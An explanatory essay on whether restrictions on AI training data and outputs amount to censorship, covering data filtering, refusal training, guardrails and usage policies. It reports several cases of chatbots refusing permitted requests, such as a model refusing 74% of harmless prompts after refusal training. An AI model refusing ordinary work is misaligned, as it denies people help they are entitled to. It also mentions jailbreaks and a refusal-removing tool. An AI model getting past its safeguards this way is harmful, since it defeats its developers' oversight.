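# Whether AI ethics can be separated from censorship in restrictions on training data and outputs

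## How AI systems are restricted, layer by layer

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. The companies that build the models, and some governments, restrict their training data and answers. A taboo list is any list of words, topics or viewpoints that a developer or government bars from a model's training data or answers. Some taboo lists contain slurs or the addresses of pornographic websites, while others contain political subjects.

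Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, point out that the technique that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold historical facts or political opinions. One of their examples is the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Ernie Bot decline to discuss. If we call the rule about bombs ethics and the rule about the massacre censorship, the difference must lie in what the rule forbids, who wrote it, whether anyone can see it, or whether anyone can get around it, rather than in the technique.

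The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for policymakers the stages in which developers build a model. Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections (its "weights") whenever a prediction is wrong. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it declines to do. The aim of this stage is usually called alignment, which means making a model behave in line with chosen intentions and values. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access and often a filter on inputs and outputs.

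Developers can restrict an AI system through its training data, its post-training or the finished product. They increasingly combine these layers so that if one safeguard fails, others still apply, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. To see what each layer does, suppose a clinic's website has a page explaining how people catch genital warts, how condoms reduce the risk and when to see a doctor.

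### Selecting the pretraining data

Most of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion documents from the archive and kept 38.7 billion. Nearly all the discarded pages were removed because they were too short, too repetitive or full of stray symbols, not because their content was taboo. Filtering by web address removed about 1%.

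That address filter is a blocklist, a list of banned words or web addresses that a program matches exactly, without regard to context. Schools usually use one widely used blocklist to control internet access, and Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a training corpus whose builders took about 4.6 million banned addresses from this list, nearly all of them adult sites. When they tested it on 832 million pages, they found that it also blocked pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, so they removed those from the list by hand.

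The clinic's page would probably survive this step. The list has a separate category for sexual education, according to a copy of its categories at OpenWrt, a router software project, and the RefinedWeb builders did not select that category. They also scored the words in each address. One word like "porn" was enough for a ban, while "sex" belonged to a group that required two matches. An address containing "sex" and "health" therefore gets through, but a page of health advice for sex workers is blocked if its address contains both "sex" and "escort".

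Other dataset builders match words in the text itself, which can remove a clinic's pages. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes the list of sexual vocabulary used to filter C4, an influential web corpus. One listed term is enough for removal, whatever the surrounding sentence is about. The RefinedWeb builders avoided this method because earlier research had found that it removed legal and medical writing.

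A classifier is a trained model that scores text for some property, such as toxicity. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, used forum comments with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene" to train one classifier to detect hate and another to detect obscenity. Because a classifier can consider more of the text than a single word, it can keep pages that a blocklist would remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons, tested both methods. In the last part of pretraining, a blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. When a classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist had flagged, the share removed fell to 4.96%.

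Classifiers also make mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters on a sentence about doctors scraping a wart to examine it. Three passed it, and the Dolma toxicity classifier flagged it. Quality classifiers compare a page with a reference collection such as Wikipedia and drop it if it looks too different. This can exclude people who don't write like an encyclopedia, even if nobody has written down a taboo.

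Only someone who controls the pretraining run can change this layer. Filtering is cheap. Olmo 3's first round of cleaning cost about $11,300 in rented computing. But a new filtering list does not affect an existing model until someone pretrains it again, which is expensive. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million hours of processor time, out of 1.49 million for the final training of every version in both sizes. Restrictions at this layer also have the deepest effect. Ball and Hackemann note that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless later training or the conversation supplies it.

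Outsiders see very little of how training data is filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and found that those for Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others, mentioned no filtering for harm. Users can't tell whether a gap in a model's knowledge comes from filtering or from a lack of writing on the subject.

### Setting the threshold

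A classifier gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and a person has to choose the score above which text is blocked. A lower threshold blocks more harmless text (false positives), while a higher one misses more harmful text (false negatives). Suppose, for illustration, that a batch of 10,000 pages contains 200 harmful pages and 9,800 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Harmful pages removed | Harmful pages missed | Harmless pages removed | Harmless share of everything removed |
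|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 140 | 10 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 140 | 60 | 98 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 190 | 10 | 980 | 84% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes 50 more harmful pages, but also 882 more harmless ones. Harmless pages outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them leads to many wrong removals. If the clinic's page scores 0.3, it is removed only at the third setting.

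The right row in the table depends on how bad it is to miss a page that should be removed compared with losing one that should be kept. That is a value judgment, even though it is set as a number. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately over-filtered so that it would miss less, which seems reasonable for biological weapons but much less so for swearing. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of captioned images, used a threshold of 0.1, which let some sexual captions through, because a lower threshold produced too many false positives.

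Quality filters can discard legitimate text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, reports that a strict cut-off on a quality scale removed mostly genuine news, recipes and stock-market reports, partly because "bet", a sign of gambling spam, also begins the Turkish word for "from concrete". After reading the discarded text, the developers loosened the cut-off. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-cleaning tool, sends documents with middling scores to a second model, and its documentation advises users with clinical or legal text to raise the score below which a document passes automatically.

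A quota avoids choosing a cutoff score, but it removes the same share of documents from every language, regardless of how much of the text is toxic. *Apertus* (2025), for example, dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language from its multilingual model's training data.

### Post-training

Suppose the clinic's page made it into the corpus and the model learned what is on it. Post-training then affects whether the model will share that information. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two main steps. First, developers show the model example requests with ideal answers. Then people, or other models, compare pairs of answers to the same request, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rank higher. If the raters prefer a polite "I can't help with that" to a frank answer about condoms, the model will become more likely to refuse such questions.

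Developers can use written rules in place of some human ratings. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", the model criticises and revises its own answers using a set of principles. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to reason over written policies before it replies. Developers can also compile sets of prompts that the model must decline, a practice that China's internet regulator reportedly requires.

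A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request. The instructions for human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. Over-refusal is refusal of a request that the developer's own policy would allow. A common example, from *aiXamine* (2025), is a model that refuses to explain "how to kill a Python process", which only means stopping a computer program. Testers measure over-refusal by counting refusals on harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, uses the 250 safe prompts in a test set called XSTest.

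An over-refusal score measures how often a model refuses requests that its developer's policy allows. It does not assess the policy itself, so a model that refuses exactly what its developer forbids has no over-refusal, however bad the policy is.

Commercial models now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions in nine languages to four of them and found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall but 2% in Zulu, so the clinic's readers might have fared differently depending on their language. These counts include only explicit refusals with no substantive content, so they would miss evasive answers.

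Sensitive subjects can still cause a smaller model to refuse a task. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in a survey about abortion as each of 627 simulated women. It refused for 8 to 10% of them, sometimes on the ground that it could not "promote" or "condone" abortion, though the task was only to pick options from a list.

The developer can change this layer, and if the model is open-weight, meaning its weights are free to download, so can anyone with a fair amount of computing power. The work costs far less than pretraining, and a developer who relies on written principles can revise them without collecting new ratings. The change persists in the model, but unlike a gap in the training data, it leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can remove it and cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") can get past it. An outsider can see a refusal, but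 usually not the ratings or instructions that produced it.

### Controls while the model is in use

The last layer of restrictions doesn't change the model itself. The company running the service can place hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation. It can also add a guardrail, a separate check on requests or answers while the model is in use. Many guardrails are classifiers, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that similar classifiers can clean training data, with a small, fast version used in the live product and a larger, slower one used offline. These classifiers involve a trade-off between false positives and misses.

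Changing a system prompt takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but it is easy to get wrong. Ball and Hackemann trace shifts in the political tone of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to apparent edits of its system prompt. After one such edit told it to be more "politically incorrect", Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. A guardrail takes more skill to build, but an operator can switch it on or off without retraining the model. Both controls are superficial because they leave the model's knowledge and tendencies unchanged.

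If the model repeats the clinic's advice, a guardrail may still flag it. Stranisci and colleagues tested their wart sentence on three guardrails. Meta's Llama Guard and an academic system called MD-Judge passed it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial", under the heading of unethical acts. That label is for cases that depend on context or policy, so whoever runs the service decides whether the user sees the sentence.

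It is often hard for outsiders to tell which layer is restricting an answer. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two published pieces on Israel's use of AI in the Gaza war, and it declined, citing blocked content, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. El Touny offers several plausible explanations for the refusal but has no way to check them. Sometimes the timing of a refusal indicates the layer. Ball and Hackemann report that journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests a filter acting on the output.

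### Acceptable-use policies

Many of these controls are based on an acceptable-use policy, a legally binding statement of what users may not do with a model. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. All 30 policies banned illegal content, but their other prohibitions varied considerably. Anthropic's policy had 69 of the 127 prohibitions, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had 6. Twenty-six policies banned misinformation or disinformation, while 21 explicitly banned sexual material involving children. Nine restricted political content such as campaigning, and eight restricted medical advice.

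These policies bind users, but developers also build them into the models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 says the company reduced the amount of policy-violating material, such as some erotic content, in the pretraining data. The disclosure was brief enough that Stranisci and Hardmeier list GPT-4 among the models whose reports mention no such filtering. Google's report on Gemini also describes removing harmful content "based on our policies". Later in development, Klyman found, the risks Meta set out to reduce in Llama 2 through human ratings matched the policy in the model's licence. Llama Guard's fourteen risk categories also derive from Meta's usage policy. What counts as an unwarranted refusal can depend on the policy too. Anthropic's tests for Claude 3 looked for harmless prompts that the model wrongly treated as violations of the company's policy.

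So one company's policy can determine what a model is trained on, what it refuses and what a filter blocks. Publishing the policy at least lets outsiders criticise it. But Klyman adds that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable, and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. A policy also only partly shows how a model will behave, because the rules for the model itself are usually broader than the rules for its users.

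People take three main positions on whether these restrictions are censorship. Some hold that every restriction is censorship, whatever its motive. Others hold that developers' restrictions are legitimate choices about their own products. A third group holds that a test can separate ethical restrictions from censorship.

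## The view that every restriction is censorship

The fullest statement of this view comes from Mona Wang and Kerem Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*. Wang studies digital surveillance and online censorship, and Göksel is an engineer who used to work on language models at Microsoft. They wrote the essay after DeepSeek's refusals on political subjects had drawn attention, while a new US administration was taking down government websites and health data. They feared that ChatGPT might soon turn away someone who urgently needed help with abortion care. Ordinary medical questions have not gone that way, since the newer models in the HealMed tests almost never refused them. But the argument doesn't depend on the forecast. Its steps are:

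1. Censorship is any intentional suppression of certain content from an information system by states or corporations.
2. A large language model is an information system, because people rely on it to find things out.
3. Alignment techniques make some outputs more likely and others less likely, and companies use them on purpose to limit what a model can produce.
4. The companies that do this are corporations, and states influence them.
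5. Therefore all alignment is censorship.

Wang and Göksel add that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable". Someone has to decide which speech is acceptable, and they regard that decision as political, whether people call it safety, moderation or silencing dissent.

### The same tools for different purposes

The third step rests on how the technology works. Wang and Göksel examine data filtering, post-training and system prompts, and find the same kind of control at each layer. Before the 2024 US presidential election, for example, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures, including registration and polling places. A company could defend that instruction as a way to avoid misleading voters, and a critic could say that the same wording kept civic information from them.

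An experiment in *Safety for Whom?* shows that refusal training depends little on its purpose. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three general tests of harmful requests, which cover much more than politics, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. It also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. A government that wanted to stop a model from discussing its opponents could use the same procedure with different prompts.

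The two purposes are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them by reducing each politically sensitive request to its topics and asking the model whether it could answer questions about them. They counted a refusal at this stage as censorship because the request no longer contained anything harmful. Their definition covers only some refusals, whereas Wang and Göksel consider every deliberate refusal a form of censorship.

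### Who holds the power

Wang and Göksel think the word "alignment" makes the companies that use it look good. Most discussion of alignment considers the dangers that models will become too powerful or that users will misuse them, but leaves out the companies that build the models and the governments that pressure those companies. If a social media company described its moderation as alignment with universal human values, people would ask whose values it meant. Wang Huanchao, a researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent, makes a related argument that value alignment is a pseudo-concept because humanity is not a single subject.

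Governments do pressure companies. Google's open model Gemma had generated false, defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn. When a Google executive explained at a US Senate hearing that language models sometimes make things up, Blackburn replied that Google should shut Gemma down. Jacob Mchangama, who writes on free speech, reports that Google disabled consumer access to the model the next day.

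The law can have a similar effect without any official making a demand. In the United States, Section 230 makes it difficult to hold a platform liable for what its users post. AI companies say that their models create content, which helps them against copyright claims but may lose them that protection. Wang and Göksel conclude that the companies have a reason to restrict too much. In their example, people could share lock-picking diagrams on Instagram, but ChatGPT refused to explain lock-picking. FIRE, an American free-speech group, makes a similar prediction in *The case for treating adults as adults*. It expects that if plaintiffs win lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for users' delusions, companies will remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users. The incentive is plausible, but one example is weak evidence of over-restriction across the industry.

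Wang and Göksel also argue that AI is more centralised than social media, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a tool for removing refusals from models, shares this worry, telling NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Yet NPR also cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a user who dislikes one company's refusals can switch to a fairly good model without them. However, Heretic can't restore what a developer filtered out of the training data.

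### Whether later models inherit restrictions

Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, known as synthetic data. Wang and Göksel predict that restrictions will "snowball" as each generation of models learns from the last. If they are right, one company's decision today could shape models that other companies build years from now.

The evidence is mixed. In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". *R1dacted* (2025) tested six student models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model with about 800,000 examples. The students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, so almost none of R1's censorship had transferred to them.

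The researchers then added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. When they added just 30, the new student censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. It also censored more answers on other sensitive subjects that the added examples did not cover. Inheritance seems to depend on whether censored answers get into the training set. A model trained only on mathematics problems collected from a censored model may inherit little of its censorship, but a few dozen censored answers can be enough to pass it on.

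What a student model learns from a teacher model also depends on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on. For *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers planted a hidden refusal habit in a teacher. Students trained only on the teacher's finished text picked up little or none of the habit, while students trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word could pick up much more.

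Viewpoints may disappear more easily than refusals spread. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), warns that models over-produce the most common patterns in their training data, so synthetic text tends to lose minority perspectives, and each round of training on it compounds the loss. That supports the prediction of a snowball, but nobody intends the loss, so it isn't censorship under Wang and Göksel's own definition.

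### Adults and their tools

Libertarians reach a similar conclusion from the user's rights. They argue that adults may read, write and ask about what they like, and that an AI model is a tool for doing so. FIRE compares chatbots with the printing press and the telegraph because a person still decides what to ask, which answers to keep and what to do with them. Eric Hartford, who publishes "uncensored" models, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media, "It's my computer, it should do what I want."

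In 2024, contributors to Time asked readers to imagine a word processor that stopped them from writing about any topic its maker considered harmful. They had asked ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American comedian convicted of obscenity in the 1960s. Both chatbots praised him for challenging the limits of free speech, then refused to give examples of how he did.

An obvious reply is that a chatbot has no right to speak. *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (Index on Censorship, 2025) quotes a Polish minister who said in 2025, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." TechFreedom, in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), answers that the right at stake is the listener's right to information. This seems correct, if incomplete, because the user loses something when ChatGPT won't quote Bruce.

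The comparison with a word processor is weaker, because a word processor contains only what its user types, while a chatbot can supply instructions the user didn't have. The comparison fits someone who wants help editing her own obscene novel, but it fits poorly if she wants a recipe for nerve gas. The Time contributors accept this, and agree that chatbots shouldn't help people make chemical weapons or child sexual abuse material. The libertarian argument is strongest against rules that protect adults from content they have asked for, and much weaker when the content would hurt somebody else.

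This view also applies more directly to governments than to companies. FIRE's case is against laws and lawsuits. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, grants that Microsoft and OpenAI have a legal right to refuse questions or even to give ideologically skewed answers. It only urges users to be wary of companies that define their guardrails so broadly.

Some adults are in no state to use the tool as FIRE describes. FIRE itself mentions a man who came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient and later took his own life. It argues that a rule written for him would treat every adult as if on suicide watch. That is a good objection to banning whole subjects for everyone, but it doesn't rule out a chatbot that responds differently once a particular user shows signs of crisis.

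A company that accepts the libertarian argument still has to find out which users are adults. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow erotica for adults by saying that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). According to *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026), OpenAI shelved the plan in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (A Crítica, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made the feature conditional on checking users' ages and that there was still no launch date in September.

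### The complaint about "safety theatre"

Some people who work on catastrophic risks from AI object to content rules because companies call them "AI safety", the name of their own field. People who resent the rules then learn to dismiss all AI safety work, including efforts to prevent a catastrophe. In an online debate among these researchers and advocates, one critic called public-facing filters "safety theatre" because they block an innocent prompt and then let the next one produce something gory or confidently false. The critic suspected that companies mainly want to protect themselves from lawsuits and bad press. If they thought a capability was truly dangerous, the critic argued, they wouldn't release the model at all, since others would soon copy it.

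Several participants disagreed. One said that "trust and safety" was already the usual name for the work of keeping pornography and racism off online platforms, so the overlap between the two fields was accidental. Another said that "censorship is bad" is no argument against any particular rule, and recalled that users had tricked a bot built on GPT-3 into making violent threats. Others doubted the evidence of damage, which consisted of a few tweets with fewer than 1,000 likes each. Their doubts were reasonable, because the tweets were evidence that some people were annoyed but told little about public opinion.

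The sharpest exchange was over the critic's advice to filter training data where possible, on the grounds that users find a visible refusal more oppressive. One participant thought it unethical to hide censorship from people and wanted it to be blatant, so that they would know what was being restricted. Wang and Göksel would presumably agree, since they complain that data filtering is opaque. They would have less sympathy for the critic's complaint as a whole, because the critic wanted to reserve the word "safety" for preventing catastrophe, and they consider the endless debate about existential risk a distraction from the power of AI companies.

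### What the word covers and whether it condemns

Wang and Göksel's definition is very broad. It covers an email provider that removes spam and a newspaper editor who cuts a paragraph, since both intentionally suppress content from an information system. Even the garbled pages that the Olmo 3 developers discarded could count as censored. Limiting the definition to content that someone suppresses because of its meaning would exempt the garbled pages. The narrower definition would still cover the editor and a company that removes a false claim about vaccines.

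Step 3 of the argument has another problem. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time, and training changes the figures to 2% and 95%. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 100%, so training can't raise one without lowering others. If making an output less likely counts as suppression, this correction censors "Sydney", and every step of pretraining censors something. If suppression means deliberately withholding content from users, the voting rule counts, but teaching a model to follow instructions does not. Wang and Göksel say that post-training is needed to make a model's outputs meaningful. On their definition, it is defensible to say that much alignment is censorship, but not that all of it is.

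They also ask how common "unintended censorship" is, although they define censorship as intentional. The question is a good one, because Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts were a side effect of its training, and the lack of intent would not have helped a user who needed those answers.

Wang and Göksel grant that censorship can be justified, so calling a rule censorship doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A reader who takes the title as an accusation is relying on the word's ordinary, hostile sense, which their definition excludes. A shared mechanism doesn't show that a rule is wrong either. The same lock can keep a burglar out or a prisoner in, and to judge it we have to know who is locking the door and why. But the shared mechanism does create a risk of misuse, which is why Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods dual-use.

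People tend to say "censorship" only when they dislike the result. Zick's *On "Censorship"* gives the example of Dave Portnoy, the founder of Barstool Sports, who said that the removal of the television host Jimmy Kimmel was not cancel culture but "consequences for your actions". A wide, neutral definition can still be useful because it makes this selective use harder. In *Does it take a government to censor?*, a Washington Examiner book reviewer accepts that even a defamation suit is censorship, and thinks saying so helps because defenders of free speech then have to explain why they allow such suits.

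Wang and Göksel would probably answer all these objections by saying that the word "censorship" helps accountability. "Alignment" suggests a technical problem for engineers to solve, while "censorship" prompts people to ask what was suppressed, who decided and how to appeal. This fits their proposals, which are research on measuring and getting around restrictions, standard transparency reports, appeals, models with open training data, and laws that don't push companies to restrict too much. None of these would abolish restrictions, so their broad definition does less harm than it first seems to. It might oblige an email provider to say what it treats as spam and let senders appeal, but that is a modest burden.

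But the people Wang and Göksel want to hold to account can also use the word "censorship" to their advantage. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected when chatbots ranked Donald Trump low on a list of presidents, and called for a fight against "this new wave of censorship", as Platformer reported in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. On Wang and Göksel's definition, an official who makes a company suppress an unflattering answer is himself the censor, and a transparency report that listed only the company's own rules would not show his involvement.

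## The view that developers' restrictions are legitimate choices

Under Wang and Göksel's definition, a company that deliberately suppresses content is a censor just as a government is. Many people who build or moderate online services reject that comparison because a government can jail a speaker, while a company can only decide what its own product will do. They defend developers' restrictions with two arguments that people often conflate. One is that only governments can censor, so a private company's rules on what its service will carry or produce, and its enforcement of them, are merely content moderation. The other is that companies can censor but are often entitled to. Only people who make the second argument have to say where that entitlement ends.

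### Whether only governments can censor

Professional moderators commonly define censorship as something only states do. In *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning*, Moses (2024) recalls using this definition as a retort while working as a moderator. Moses also quotes Dave Willner, a former executive at Facebook and OpenAI, who said that Mark Zuckerberg "does not own any prisons".

Moses gives three reasons for distinguishing "moderation" from "censorship". Governments censor to enforce political uniformity, while moderators want as many people as possible to take part without getting hurt. Accusations of censorship damage a difficult profession whose members mostly act in good faith. And people banned from Facebook can go to another platform, such as Truth Social.

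None of these arguments shows that companies can't censor. The contrast in aims compares bad governments with well-run companies, but governments also ban threats, and companies also remove things to protect their income. The harm to moderators is a reason to use the word "censorship" carefully, whatever it means. The point about other platforms fits badly with the definition that only governments can censor, because under that definition a company that owned every platform on earth still wouldn't be a censor. Moses concedes that censorship is a moral concept as well as a legal one, and that "something feels off" when private gatekeepers silence disfavoured groups.

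In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*, the philosophers Andrew I. Cohen and Andrew Jason Cohen argue that if only governments could censor, the word "government" in "government censorship" would be redundant. In *Free Speech and Non-State Censors*, the first chapter of *Private Censorship*, J. P. Messina recalls the German students who publicly burned books in 1933. They acted independently of the state, and it would be strange to say they weren't censoring anything.

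The state-only definition is still useful in American law, where the First Amendment protects speech from the government but not from private companies. Someone who says a removal by Facebook "isn't censorship" may mean only that the company broke no constitutional rule, which can be true even if the removal was unfair.

### Two definitions that include companies

Cohen and Cohen define censorship as one agent intentionally taking away or withholding another's liberty to express themselves or communicate. The agent can be a state, a company or a parent, and its reason doesn't matter. On this definition, hanging up on a telemarketer is censorship, and so is a journal editor's rejection of a manuscript. They know that most such cases are harmless, but they want to settle whether something is censorship before asking whether it is wrong.

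Messina replies that if every restraint on speech is censorship, it is mysterious why anyone would care to talk about censorship. Messina defines censorship as the attempted suppression of expressive content because the censor thinks the content is dangerous, sees it as a threat to moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or expects it to hurt the censor's material interests.

Messina's definition of censorship requires one of those three motives, while Cohen and Cohen's requires only intent. Messina also counts failed attempts to keep content from an audience, whereas Cohen and Cohen require that a person has actually lost some liberty to communicate. Under both definitions, private parties can censor, and some censorship is permissible.

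| Case | State-only definition | Cohen and Cohen | Messina |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state jails a man for a pamphlet against conscription | Censorship | Censorship | Censorship |
| A chair stops a committee member from speaking out of turn | Not censorship | Censorship | Not censorship |
| A television network cuts a scene that could hurt its business | Not censorship | Censorship | Censorship |
| A heckler tries to silence a speaker he thinks dangerous, and fails | Not censorship | Not censorship | Censorship |
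| A developer trains a chatbot to refuse bomb-making instructions | Not censorship | Unclear | Censorship |

On Cohen and Cohen's account, it is unclear whether a chatbot censors a user by refusing to give him instructions, because he can still say whatever he likes. The refusal is censorship only if the liberty to communicate includes getting information from a machine. Messina discusses a similar case in which television executives cut a scene that accurately shows how to build a bomb from household goods. Messina calls the cut censorship but thinks it is permissible and arguably obligatory. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's rule about bombs and its rule about the Tiananmen Square massacre are both censorship, but the first is much easier to justify.

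Messina's definition exempts the routine cleaning of training data, but it makes censorship depend on motives that outsiders rarely know. Under it, a developer that has its model refuse legal questions is censoring if it fears lawsuits, but only controlling quality if it does so because the model answers them badly. The material-interest motive is also hard to limit, since a company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason for almost everything it does. Messina distinguishes an editor who rejects an article to make room for a better one from an editor who rejects it to protect the paper's finances. Chatbot developers can seldom give the first reason, because a chatbot has no page limit.

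### Why companies may have more freedom than states

Cohen and Cohen argue that owning something normally includes the right to exclude others from it for any reason, except in an emergency. They answer critics of this right rather than defending it directly, mainly with what they call the substitution objection: a speaker shut out of one venue can use another, such as a pavement, a rented billboard or a letter to a newspaper. They admit that some substitutes cost more or work less well, but they argue that a new coffee shop also raises costs for the one next door, and nobody thinks that justifies banning it. Owners who exclude people unfairly still risk boycotts and public shaming.

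Messina considers the argument that we should prohibit private censorship because it damages autonomy, democracy and the search for truth, just as state censorship does. Messina replies that politicians also have a long record of abusing even narrow powers over speech. In the First World War, the United States jailed the socialist Charles Schenck for a pamphlet urging men to resist the draft, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by comparing the pamphlet to shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. Nobody goes to jail when a newspaper editor abuses the power to reject articles. A law against private censorship would also give the state a new power over editors.

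Messina also doubts that platforms do more harm than good to public debate, since they have given billions of people an audience, and anyone they ban can still use the outlets that existed before platforms did. Leaving a platform is also far easier than leaving a country. A law that made companies carry views they loathe would interfere with their freedom of association.

Much of this applies to chatbots. When ChatGPT refused to explain lock-picking, it did not remove any books or videos on the subject. That defence would weaken if people relied on chatbots so heavily that the older sources lost their audiences and disappeared.

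### The argument that moderation is a duty

Jeffrey Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, goes further and argues that platforms have a duty to other people to moderate speech that wrongfully harms or endangers someone, such as incitement, racist harassment, dangerous falsehoods and bomb-making recipes. He starts from the duty to rescue. If you can easily save a drowning person, you must, and a company that learns of a dangerous post can easily delete it. But a duty to rescue doesn't require a passer-by to hire lifeguards, so it can't explain why a platform should search for dangerous posts.

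Howard appeals to complicity. Someone who provides a space where others will foreseeably do wrong, and takes no reasonable steps to prevent it, shares responsibility for what they do. Howard's example is a parking garage whose owner refuses to install proper lighting. The owner can be complicit without wanting any crimes to happen, but the crimes must be foreseeable. A taxi driver, for example, isn't complicit when a passenger goes on to kill someone in a bar fight. The garage owner also doesn't have to prevent every crime, because that would mean closing the garage, which would be a loss to the public. For a platform, reasonable steps include searching for wrongful posts and deleting them.

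Platforms also decide how many people see a post. If an algorithm pushes a call to violence into the feeds of people who never followed its author, the company is like an arms dealer who sells a terrorist a larger weapon, and Howard thinks it must accept greater burdens to avoid doing so. Amplification can even make harmless speech harmful. One person's confused doubts about climate change do little damage, but an algorithm that spreads thousands of similar posts can help a dangerous falsehood gain acceptance. In such cases the platform may only need to stop promoting the posts.

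The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that the large platforms have become public forums, and so must be as neutral towards speech as a state must be. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to allow pornography. Newspapers and television also matter to public debate, yet they choose which views to take seriously. Even if platforms had the same duties as a state, the reasons for those duties would matter. If the reason states shouldn't ban hate speech is that they might abuse their power to imprison people, a company without that power could still ban it.

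The reply about prisons wouldn't persuade Kramer, as Howard recognises, because Kramer thinks the speech itself deserves protection. The pornography example is also limited, because a platform can ban pornography for everyone and still treat both sides of a political dispute alike. A critic could therefore give up Kramer's full neutrality and object only to viewpoint restrictions, which bar one side of a question and allow the other. Howard partly accepts this narrower objection, allowing that platforms may have a duty not to discriminate against views without justification.

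### From removing speech to declining to produce it

Howard suggests that his framework also applies to search engines, but chatbots are a harder case. A platform removes something a person has already said, while a chatbot declines to write something new. This difference strengthens the argument from complicity in one way. If a man asks a chatbot for a hundred threatening messages to his ex-wife and it complies, its developer has supplied the threats themselves.

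Unlike a moderator, who can read a finished post, a model often has to guess what the user will do with an answer. Someone who asks how abusers isolate their partners may be an abuser, a victim or a novelist. Applying Howard's test of reasonable steps would then mean weighing the few who would misuse the answer against everyone else who needs it.

The argument about amplification fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot usually gives its answer to one person who asked for it. The point about harmless posts in bulk still applies, however. Leaving the best argument for a political position out of one answer has little effect, but the same omission in millions of conversations could distort a public debate. By Howard's reasoning, developers may therefore have a duty to avoid some restrictions as well as to impose others.

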